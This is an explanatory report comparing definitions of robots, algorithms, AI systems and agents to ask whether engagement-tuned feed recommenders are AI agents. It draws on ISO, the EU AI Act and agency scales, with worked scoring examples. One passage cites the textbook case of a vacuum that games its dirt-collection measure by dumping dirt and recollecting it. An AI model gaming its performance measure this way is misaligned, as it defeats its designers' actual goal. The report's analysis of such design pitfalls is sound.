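# Defining AI agents: how they differ from robots, algorithms and recommender systems

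## What robots, algorithms, AI systems and recommenders are

An AI agent is, at minimum, an artificial system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about what else the term should require. In *Agentic AI*, an overview for the French data protection authority, Darous (2026) found no universally accepted definition. The overview cites a February 2026 report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that identifies about ten definitions. Some official definitions are broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner, while others cover only systems built around a language model, the kind of AI that generates text.

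A recommender is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video on a video site. The companies that run feeds usually tune it for engagement, which they measure through behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Recommenders are the hardest case to classify because they have no body, hold no conversation and do nothing until somebody opens the app, yet they choose which few of millions of possible items a person will see, and they choose them to increase a measured quantity. Some writers conclude that a recommender is an agent whose goal can conflict with those of its users. Others regard it as a tool and consider the company behind it to be the agent.

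People on every side of this dispute use three older terms to make their case. They say that a recommender is obviously not a robot, that it is only an algorithm, or that it is an AI system like any other. How much each claim proves depends on how its term is defined.

### Robots

*Robotics* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary for the field, gives the standard engineering definition of a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means the machine has powered parts that produce motion. Autonomy here is the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. A robot includes its control system, so the software that steers an arm is part of a robot but would not be a robot by itself.

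This definition excludes some similar machines, which ISO calls robotic devices. A remotely operated arm is excluded because a person guides it, and an unpowered exoskeleton because it has no motors. But ISO sets no minimum for the "degree of autonomy", and a factory arm that runs the same task program all day counts as an industrial robot. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), keeps the definition and changes only its notes.

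An older and looser definition, common in robotics teaching, is that a robot senses, thinks and acts. This excludes wind-up toys, which sense nothing, and remotely operated arms, because a person does the thinking. But "thinks" is ambiguous. If comparing a temperature with a target counts as thinking, a thermostat is a robot, but if thinking requires planning, many of the factory arms that ISO means to cover are not. The definition also doesn't require a body, so a program that reads a web page and posts a comment could count as sensing and acting.

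The dispute over whether software "bots" are robots begins with that gap. Common usage is a good argument for calling them robots. For decades, website owners have kept a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that search engines' crawling programs should not visit, and software firms sell "robotic process automation", meaning programs that fill in forms and copy data from one application to another. Losing work to such a program also affects a clerk in much the same way as losing it to a physical machine. Engineers reply that people who write safety rules for machines need a term for things that can hit or crush people or drop objects, and that a term that also covers web crawlers is useless for that purpose. ISO's use of "mechanism" supports the engineers, and this report uses "robot" in that physical sense from here on.

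A feed recommender is not a robot, but only because it has no moving parts. Like a robot, it carries out its intended task without human intervention and responds to the current state of its surroundings, using logged clicks instead of sensor readings. The lack of a body rules it out as an agent only if agents need bodies.

### Algorithms

Computer scientists usually start from five conditions that Donald Knuth set out in his work on programming. The University of Washington's *Algorithm*, a page of course notes, explains them briefly:

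- Finiteness: the process ends after a finite number of steps.
- Definiteness: each step has a precise definition.
- Input: the procedure has data to work on.
- Output: the procedure yields a result, or an indication that it found none.
- Effectiveness: the steps are simple enough for whoever or whatever has to perform them.

Long division passes. "Season to taste" fails on definiteness, and a program that runs until somebody pulls the plug fails on finiteness.

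Specialists have not agreed on the exact mathematics behind these conditions. A column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, describes a symposium at which the two key speakers, Gurevich and Moschovakis, gave very different answers, even for classical procedures that run one step after another. Gurevich defined every algorithm in terms of an abstract state machine, which moves between states made of arbitrary data structures. Without a rigorous definition, nobody can say for certain when two programs describe the same algorithm.

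A philosophical account starts instead from how people name, teach and use algorithms, and arrives at a stricter definition. An algorithm is an abstract, finite set of instructions, made up of smaller steps, that anyone can follow without judgement or insight. It also has a purpose and starting conditions. For example, repeatedly halving the remaining pages of a phone book has the purpose of finding a name, and it works only if the names are already in order. This definition excludes recipes, because a cook can follow one well or badly, and mathematical definitions, because they state what something is rather than what to do. It also excludes large systems that run continuously, such as flight simulators, because they never reach a final answer, although they contain many algorithms.

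Outside computer science, "the algorithm" often means the whole system that decides what appears on a platform. Culture Digitally's essay *Algorithm* contrasts engineers, for whom algorithms are often quite simple, with the public, for whom the word means something impossibly complex. Professionals also use the word loosely. *Occluded algorithms (2019)*, a paper in *Big Data and Society*, distinguishes a "structural programming" definition, close to the one used in computer science, from a "systemic" definition that emerges from observing how people discuss software at work and in everyday settings.

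A feed shows how different the two senses of "algorithm" are. Its last step is to sort posts by score. Engineers could replace one sorting algorithm with another without any user noticing, because each puts the same scores in the same order. If they instead doubled the value that the system attaches to a reply, everybody's feed would look different, even though the sorting algorithm was the same. When users complain that a platform has changed its algorithm, they usually mean a change like this or a newly trained model.

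In machine learning, "algorithm" usually means the set of instructions a computer executes to learn from data, and "model" means the structured information that results, according to the statistician Kristian Lum, quoted in FlowingData's *Definition of an algorithm*. A simple model might be a list of learned numbers, called parameters, one to multiply each input by. Dourish similarly distinguishes programs from algorithms. A program contains material that isn't part of any algorithm, and its particular implementation brings constraints that an algorithm doesn't have.

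In the strict sense, a recommender contains algorithms for training a model, computing predictions from it and sorting the results. The service as a whole is not an algorithm in this sense, because it has no last step. In the public sense, it is an algorithm by definition. In either sense, calling a feed "just an algorithm" does not show that it is not an agent. Chess programs also run algorithms, and so do systems that write and test software for hours on their own. If running an algorithm ruled out agency, no computer program could be an agent, and an argument for that conclusion would need more than the meaning of the word "algorithm".

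### AI systems

"AI system" is a term of law and policy, so its definitions are more deliberate. Under the OECD's definition, revised in 2023, an AI system is a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition also includes the point that systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

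Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act follows this text closely, but moves autonomy and adaptation into the definition proper. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the result into seven elements. Most of them exclude very little:

- "Machine-based" covers anything that computes, including quantum computers and even biological systems that provide computing capacity.
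- Autonomy is a necessary condition, but a system has enough of it if it can produce an output that no human controlled by hand or specified exactly.
- Adaptiveness, meaning that the system goes on learning while in use, is optional, because the article has the word "may".
- Objectives can be implicit, so an observer may deduce them from how the system behaves.
- The last two elements, the kinds of output and their influence on an environment, fit most software that anybody would bother to run.

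Inference is therefore what separates AI systems from other software. The Commission judges this mainly by how people built the system. A system infers how to generate outputs if its builders used machine learning, which derives a model from data, or a logic- or knowledge-based approach, which draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the definition. A system, including a recommender, that stops learning at release is still an AI system because the inference took place while its makers were building it.

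The Commission goes on to exclude four kinds of software.

- Software that speeds up or approximates established optimisation methods, such as a program that predicts network traffic so that a satellite operator can allocate bandwidth. The Commission puts linear and logistic regression under this heading.
- Basic data processing, such as a database filter, a spreadsheet or a sales dashboard.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and rates positions by a ready-made formula.
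- Simple prediction, such as taking last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

These boundaries are less clear than the list suggests. The Commission names search methods among the logic-based techniques that make something an AI system, but excludes a chess program that uses search. The sharpest objection is to the exclusion of logistic regression, a long-established way to estimate a probability. It computes a weighted sum z of the inputs and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that the method is within the Act's scope when an authority uses it to evaluate who is eligible for public benefits. The Commission's stated reason for the exclusion is that the software in question improves computing performance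 and does not adjust a decision-making model. In a benefits office the regression is the decision-making model, so ICCL's argument seems stronger. The same argument applies to feeds, because logistic regression can estimate the chance that a user will click on a post.

Large feeds are easier to classify. The Commission notes that both AI and non-AI systems can produce recommendations, and it associates AI systems with large-scale data, a high degree of personalisation and real-time adaptation to user behaviour. It also mentions personalised content recommendations as a use of reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. A feed ranked by a model trained on user behaviour is an AI system on any reading, but a list that simply shows the newest posts first is not, because sorting by date is basic data processing.

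The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, while its intended purpose is to help a department with its work. The definition doesn't require the two to match, so a video site might intend its recommender to help people find things they enjoy but give it the objective of raising watch time.

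None of this has changed since. The European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) announced the guidelines on 6 February 2025, and the formal text followed on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, amends the AI Act by rewriting the definition of a "safety component" and adding definitions of smaller companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to Article 3(1).

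### Recommenders and how a feed works

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a separate definition for recommender systems. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reproduces the definition, which covers any "fully or partially automated system" that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to its users or to prioritise that information. It also covers search results and any other way of "determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". *DSA Recital 70*, part of the law's preamble, adds highlighting by text or other visual means.

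The definition contains nothing about learning, inference or objectives. Under it, the newest-first list is a recommender system because it determines the order of what people see, but it is not an AI system. A spam filter built by machine learning is an AI system but arguably not a recommender. The two legal categories therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Debates about agency concern recommenders that belong to both categories, learn from data and have been tuned by their makers for engagement. From here on, "recommender" means a system of this kind unless otherwise noted.

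Platforms differ in the details, but a feed of this kind typically goes through six steps.

1. Gathering candidates. A platform may hold many millions of posts, too many to examine closely in the moment after somebody opens the app. Quick, rough methods pull out a few hundred or a few thousand: recent posts from accounts that the user follows, posts that people with similar habits liked, posts that are spreading fast.
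2. Predicting responses. For each candidate, a trained model estimates how likely this user is to like it, to reply to it, to watch it to the end, and so on. It works from the user's past behaviour, the features of the post and circumstances such as the time of day.
3. Weighting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products. People at the company choose the weights, which express how much the company values each response.
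4. Ranking. The system sorts the candidates by score. Further rules then remove posts that the user has already seen, break up runs of posts from one account and make room for adverts.
5. Logging. The system records what it showed, in which position, and what the user did.
6. Retraining. The log becomes training data, and a new version of the model replaces the old one.

The core of steps 2 to 4 fits in one line. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted probabilities of the different responses, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, then

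score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

This example has two posts and three responses, weighted 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 0.5 for a full watch. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real platform.

| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Full watch (weight 0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Post B | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.54 |

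Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and less likely to watch it through, because replies supply 0.40 of its 0.54 points. The order depends on the reply weight as much as on the user. With a reply weight of w, post A scores 0.25 + 0.01w and post B scores 0.14 + 0.04w, so post A ranks first when w is below about 3.7. A furious reply counts the same as a grateful one unless the company adds a separate prediction for the difference, or a negative weight for signs of annoyance such as hiding a post.

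In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A feed's policy, for example, takes a user and a set of candidate items and returns an ordered list. A reward is the number a learning system is trained to maximize. A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters no longer change while it is in use. A retraining loop is the repeated cycle in which user responses to a model's outputs become training data for its next version.

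A model can appear to learn even when its parameters are fixed. Somebody who watches three cooking videos in the afternoon may see more of them in the evening because the user's recent history is one of the model's inputs. Learning in the strict sense happens at step 6. The log used for it is skewed because it records responses only to posts that earlier versions of the model showed, not how the user would have reacted to others.

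In the six-step design, the model in step 2 usually comes from supervised learning, which adjusts the model until its predictions match the responses in the log. Training rewards a correct prediction that a user will ignore a post as much as a correct prediction of a click. People add the push towards engagement afterwards, through the weights and the sorting.

Reinforcement learning builds that push into the training itself. The philosopher Barnaby Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, takes as a main example a neural network that controls the recommendations on a video platform like YouTube, with watch time as the reward. Two things make the task hard: most users never come across most videos, so the data is thin, and the number of possible recommendations is enormous. Such a system does not have to maximise only the next few minutes. As Crook specifies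 it, training aims at the expected total reward over some period, with a discount on what comes later:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose one video would hold a user for 10 minutes tonight but leave them with no wish to come back tomorrow, while another would hold the same user for 6 minutes tonight and 6 tomorrow. With γ at 0.9, the first is worth 10 and the second is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4, so the policy with the highest total reward shows the second video. With γ at 0, the second is worth only 6, so the policy shows the first. A learner that counts only the immediate reward of an action is called a myopic learner. Two feeds can look alike on the screen even if only one of them uses a myopic learner.

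### Five test cases

This report uses five examples to compare definitions. The thermostat switches a heater on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm. The robot vacuum drives itself around a floor and avoids obstacles. The image classifier takes a picture as input and outputs a label, such as "car". The feed recommender is the system just described. In the language-model coding agent, a user describes a programming task, and a language model breaks it into steps, writes code, runs it, reads the results and continues from there.

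| Test case | Robot (ISO) | Algorithm (strict sense) | AI system (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Runs one, if digital | No, if it follows a fixed rule |
| Robot vacuum | Yes | Runs several | Depends on how its makers built it |
| Image classifier | No | Runs one for each picture | Yes |
| Feed recommender | No | Runs several for each visit | Yes |
| Coding agent | No | Runs many | Yes |

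The categories overlap. A vacuum that bounces off walls by fixed rules is a robot but not an AI system, while one that has learned from labelled images to recognise a sock is both. Its image classifier is a clear case under the AI Act, since the European Commission gives image classification as an example of supervised learning. Thermostats are harder to classify than their row in the table suggests. An old one with a metal strip that bends as it warms computes nothing and so runs no algorithm, although its behaviour matches a simple rule. A modern one that opens and closes a motorised valve comes closer to "positioning", a term in ISO's definition of a robot, than most people would expect.

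The table also does not show that a recommender's outputs affect its later inputs, whereas an image classifier can label a million pictures without changing the next one. What people see influences what they click on, and their clicks go into the recommender's log. The thermostat's outputs also affect its later inputs, through the air in the room, and so do the coding agent's, because it reads the results of the code it has just run. Definitions of "agent" differ on whether such a feedback loop is enough for agency.

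The coding agent's name doesn't show what kind of system it is, because product labels change over time. Darous observes that people once called Siri and Alexa voice assistants and now increasingly call similar tools conversational agents, although what the tools do for users has stayed somewhat comparable.

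## The broad view: agents sense and act, to a greater or lesser degree

Under the broadest definitions, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. On this view, the feed recommender and the coding agent are both agents, and the useful question is how much agency each has.

### Three definitions

The best-known version of this view comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. They define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators, the parts that produce effects. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files or sending packets.

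An agent function describes the agent's behaviour by giving an action for every possible history of inputs. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the textbook, writes it as

f : P* → A

where P* is the set of possible input histories and A is the set of actions. For a feed, the history is whatever the system has logged so far, and the action is an ordered list of posts.

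A rational agent picks the action with the best expected result on some performance measure. Designers choose the measure, and a poor choice can reward behavior they don't want. A vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it collects, for example, can maximize its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. Russell and Norvig therefore advise designers to measure the result they want, such as a clean floor.

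A feed fits this description closely. It scores each post by its expected value to the company, so sorting by score means choosing the posts with the highest expected value. The textbook gives a similar example, a program that scans internet news sources, shows users the interesting items and sells advertising space. To do well, the program has to learn what interests each user and advertiser.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey article with the same title as the textbook chapter, ask for more. Their "weak notion" of agency has four properties:

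- Autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does more than respond.

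A stronger notion, common among AI researchers at the time, adds concepts that people usually apply to each other, such as belief, intention and obligation.

A recommender has autonomy and reactivity, since the article counts a user at a graphical interface as an environment. Pro-activeness is less clear. A feed waits for someone to open the app but then selects items nobody asked for, and a system that also sends notifications is more pro-active. Social ability is its weakest point, because taps and ranked lists are a very limited language. Still, one of the article's opening examples is an assistant that sorts a user's email by importance and picks out a news article close to the user's own work. Both tasks are recommendation, although the assistant also consults other assistants and fetches a technical report.

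Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, with its actions affecting what it senses later. An agent can have its "own agenda" even if a designer built in its goals.

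A payroll program fails this definition because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and after running once it does nothing until somebody calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors a writer's typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might pass. The task alone therefore doesn't determine whether the software is an agent.

Franklin and Graesser put this definition at the top of a classification that divides agents into biological, robotic and computational ones. Computational agents include software agents and the creatures of artificial-life simulations, and software agents include task-specific programs, entertainment programs and computer viruses. Across these groups, agents also differ in whether they learn, communicate, move between machines or have a believable personality. A feed recommender would be a task-specific software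 agent, and one that learns if retraining counts as learning.

Whether something is an agent also depends on where it is. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. Similarly, a ranking model is not an agent while engineers test it on an old log, because its rankings don't affect its later input. In a live feed they do, through users' clicks. However, it is the whole service that counts as an agent. A single call to the ranking model looks more like the payroll program, since it returns a list and stops.

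| | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Franklin and Graesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, it only reacts | Yes |
| Robot vacuum | Yes | Doubtful, little social ability | Yes |
| Image classifier | Yes | No | No, its labels don't affect its later input |
| Feed recommender | Yes | Yes, if taps and lists count as communication | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

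The image classifier has a "yes" in the first column because the textbook lists a satellite image analysis system among its types of agent. That system's action is to display a category for the scene.

### The thermostat objection

Thermostats count as agents under two of these three definitions. Roli lists them alongside humans and robots, and Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat meets all their conditions. They concede that the resulting class is probably "too large to be useful as is". They also point out that the textbook definition can be even broader, because every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

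People who call a feed an agent usually want to draw a conclusion from it, for example that the feed's goal may conflict with its users' goals. The broad view can't support that conclusion, because it counts thermostats as agents too. People who argue this way also have to show that feeds learn from people, choose among millions of items and influence what people do next. Those facts would support the conclusion just as well without the word "agent".

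A vague term also causes practical problems. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term". Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that this has happened. Two papers at one AI conference centred on "agents". In one, the agents were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they were systems that learned to play games such as hide and seek by reinforcement learning. Researchers can learn little about one kind of system from a test designed for the other.

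The textbook defends the concept as "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could describe a calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after receiving "2 + 2 =", but that wouldn't help anyone understand calculators. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow a similar example from Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. This description is consistent but pointless, because a simpler mechanical one is available.

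This defence makes agency depend on whether the description is useful, an idea that prediction-based tests develop much further. It doesn't show that the definition is a good way to sort systems. The objection is too strong if it means that no broad definition sorts systems, since Franklin and Graesser's excludes payroll programs and image classifiers. But their definition puts a thermostat and a video feed in the same class, and anyone worried about feeds needs to distinguish the two.

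### Agency as a matter of degree

More recent supporters of the broad view reply that a thermostat may be an agent, but has very little agency. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to treat agency as a yes-or-no property. They list four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
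- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if somebody had designed or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching and selecting itself.

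Chan and colleagues do not consider autonomy alone enough for agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but in their view these robots have no agency, because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. The textbook, by contrast, lists a robot that picks parts off a conveyor belt as an agent.

A thermostat scores low on these four characteristics. It affects the room directly and has a measurable target, but its rule specifies exactly what to do and it plans nothing. A feed scores high on the first three, because nobody tells it which posts to show a given user, nobody approves each list, and it has a numerical objective. Its score for planning depends on its training. A recommender trained to optimize only immediate results scores low, while one trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement over weeks scores higher. Chan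 and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already put recommenders trained by reinforcement learning into their live products.

They use the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They insist that using the word does not shift responsibility from people to software, just as an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency in terms of seven capacities. An agent may represent its environment and its options, have goals, assign expected values to possible actions, choose among them, plan and monitor sequences of actions, learn when results differ from expectations, and do all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so an agent's "agential profile" is its position in a seven-dimensional space.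 Crook also uses this phrase in discussing the risks of recommenders. A motion-sensitive light switch barely has any of the seven capacities. The larva of a sponge, which can swim towards light and find a place to settle, has a low profile, as does a robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room.

Chai and Railton note that people don't usually consider image recognisers to be agents, because they take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. A feed's model also only predicts, but the service acts on the predictions by sorting and showing posts. The six-step feed has a version of every capacity except planning. It learns in roughly their sense, because training lowers the model's estimate when a predicted click doesn't happen. It is harder to say whether that learning belongs to the recommender or to the company that retrains it.

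Bent combines a spectrum with a minimum. To be an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements:

- It makes measurable and lasting changes to its environment.
- It pursues goals through multi-step planning, and those goals adapt to circumstances.
- It keeps a representation of its environment that persists between interactions.

Bent rates a system that meets the minimum as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (roughly, consistency and memory over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A standard robot vacuum meets the minimum. It rates as intermediate for autonomy, and also for temporal coherence because it stores maps and its charger's location. It reaches only the threshold level for interaction and goals, and learning is its weakest dimension. Basic classifiers and simple chatbots don't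 meet the minimum.

Bent treats recommenders as a boundary case. Some qualify as agents because they keep a record of each user, pursue a clear goal and have a real effect on how users behave, but many only match statistical patterns. The goal requirement is hard to apply. Bent says that optimising towards a fixed target is not enough, but also that a recommender can qualify through "clear goal-directed behavior in optimizing recommendations". A feed that maximises watch time has a fixed target, and one with a myopic learner does not plan multiple steps ahead. A strict reading of the requirement excludes most six-step feeds but might admit some trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement.

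Ratings like these also need measurements. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) matches existing metrics and benchmarks to the five dimensions and collects them in a public resource called the Agent Compendium. One navigation measure scores a failed trip as 0 and a successful trip as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, so a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. A measure of tool use awards 1 point for the best use of a tool, deducts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. These measures suit robots and coding agents. A feed doesn't travel or use tools, and neither measure captures its main effect on its environment, which is on what people look at.

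### Scoring the recommender

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the most detailed levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They adapt their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. In the table, the "principal" is the person or group that directs the system.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No ability in any domain |
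| 1 | Does one automated task, with direct oversight of the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | A goal broken into subgoals | Several different domains |
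| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

The fourth dimension, efficacy, combines how much a system can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. A system that only observes gets 0. Otherwise the levels follow a simple formula:

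efficacy = i + e

Here i is 1 for minor impact, 2 for intermediate and 3 for comprehensive. The value of e is 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for a mediated one and 2 for a physical one. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through what people decide and do.

The feed recommender scores 4 for autonomy. It orders posts for every user without anyone approving the lists, while engineers watch for faults and step in when they occur. A 3 could also be justified, because people choose the weights, which is arguably the critical decision.

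Efficacy is harder to score. The feed's environment is mediated, since a post changes nothing outside the app until somebody reads it and reacts. A single ranking has a minor impact, which would give a score of 2. But a feed runs all day for many people, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say putting an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply increases its efficacy. Intermediate impact, meaning noticeable and persistent change, gives 3. Someone who thinks feeds reshape public life would choose comprehensive impact and give 4, the same as a self-driving car. The score therefore depends on how feeds affect people, which is one of the facts in dispute.

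Goal complexity is low, because people settled the trade-off between likes and replies when they fixed the weights, leaving the system a single number to maximise. A myopic learner scores 1, and a system trained to raise engagement over a long sequence of recommendations scores 2. Generality is 1, because a model that ranks videos can't do anything else, although a service that also ranks search results and adverts might reach 2.

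The first four rows of the next table show Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores, and the last two apply their levels to the test cases. AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, and Waymo runs driverless cars.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
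| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Feed recommender | 4 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last row complicates the reply to the thermostat objection. A thermostat has a minor impact on a physical environment, so its efficacy is 1 + 2 = 3, the same as the feed's. If the feed uses a myopic learner, only autonomy separates the two. Even that difference is debatable, because a thermostat does all of its one task without oversight, which sounds like level 5. The scheme has no dimension for learning and no explicit measure of how many people a system affects, which are two of the largest differences between a thermostat and a feed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the efficacy levels initial guidance and suggest that scale, speed and reversibility could refine them; counting scale would easily separate the two cases.

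Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object to ranking autonomy on a single scale, because a robot that needs no help on an orderly factory floor may need a lot in a crowded public space. They argue that agency also requires actions to follow from something like beliefs and desires. They propose to measure it by empowerment, the most information a system's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. In a simulated T-shaped maze, empowerment separated versions of an agent they had set up to have zero, intermediate and high agency.

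Empowerment is more exact than a set of levels, but it can rank a feed below a thermostat, depending on whether one counts a single choice or the whole service. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A thermostat that can reliably make a room warmer or cooler has close to 1 bit per choice. Suppose a feed chooses between a post that a user would click 10% of the time and one they would click 1% of the time, and observes only whether they click. Its empowerment is about 0.03 bits per choice, or roughly 30,000 bits over a million independent choices.

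### Whether a profile can answer a yes-or-no question

Measuring agency by degrees is compatible with the fact that a law either applies to a system or doesn't. A speed limit, for example, sets a clear rule for a continuous quantity without defining "fast".

Having several dimensions is a bigger problem. One system clearly has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The Waymo car passes this test against the feed, but the feed and ChatGPT-3.5 can't be ranked, because the feed is higher on autonomy and efficacy and lower on the other two. Adding up the levels doesn't help, because the concept of agency gives no basis for deciding which dimension should count for more. If the feed gets 2 for goal complexity, it and ChatGPT-3.5 both total 10. Counting autonomy twice puts the feed ahead by 14 to 12, while counting generality twice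 puts the chatbot ahead by 13 to 11.

A legislator could instead set thresholds on particular dimensions. A rule for systems that score at least 4 for autonomy and 3 for efficacy would cover the feed and the Waymo car but neither chatbot. Requiring at least 3 for goal complexity would cover the car and both chatbots but not the feed. The legislator has to choose between these rules based on the harm they want to prevent, and does not then need to decide whether the feed is "really" an agent.

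Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend something close to this, with different safeguards for different parts of a profile. Under their approach, a feed would need continuous monitoring and a way to override it because it is highly autonomous. Its simple goal makes it fairly easy to test whether it does what the company asked, though not whether the company asked for the right thing. Its narrow range suggests sector-specific rules. The Digital Services Act already takes this approach by regulating recommender systems according to what they do, whether or not they count as agents.

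A profile is much less helpful when a rule already uses the term "AI agent" without specifying levels. A court or regulator then needs a minimum, and among these graded schemes only Bent offers an explicit set of requirements. Some recommenders meet them and others don't, and Bent accepts that two systems with similar overall designs may be classified differently because of how their makers built and deployed them. Those details of a commercial feed are usually available only inside the company, so a regulator would need access to the system to determine whether the rule applied.

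## Tests of agency by prediction and by intervention

The graded schemes score a system on a list of capacities, some of which only its makers can inspect. Other researchers test behaviour instead. Some ask whether assuming the system has a goal predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does. Others ask whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A recommendation feed can pass one test and fail the other, mostly because its ranking model may be frozen while the process that produces new versions keeps learning.

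### Prediction: does a goal explain the behaviour?

The prediction tests come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, while one taking the design stance relies on how the thing is supposed to work. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system will do, without anyone having to find a goal inside it.

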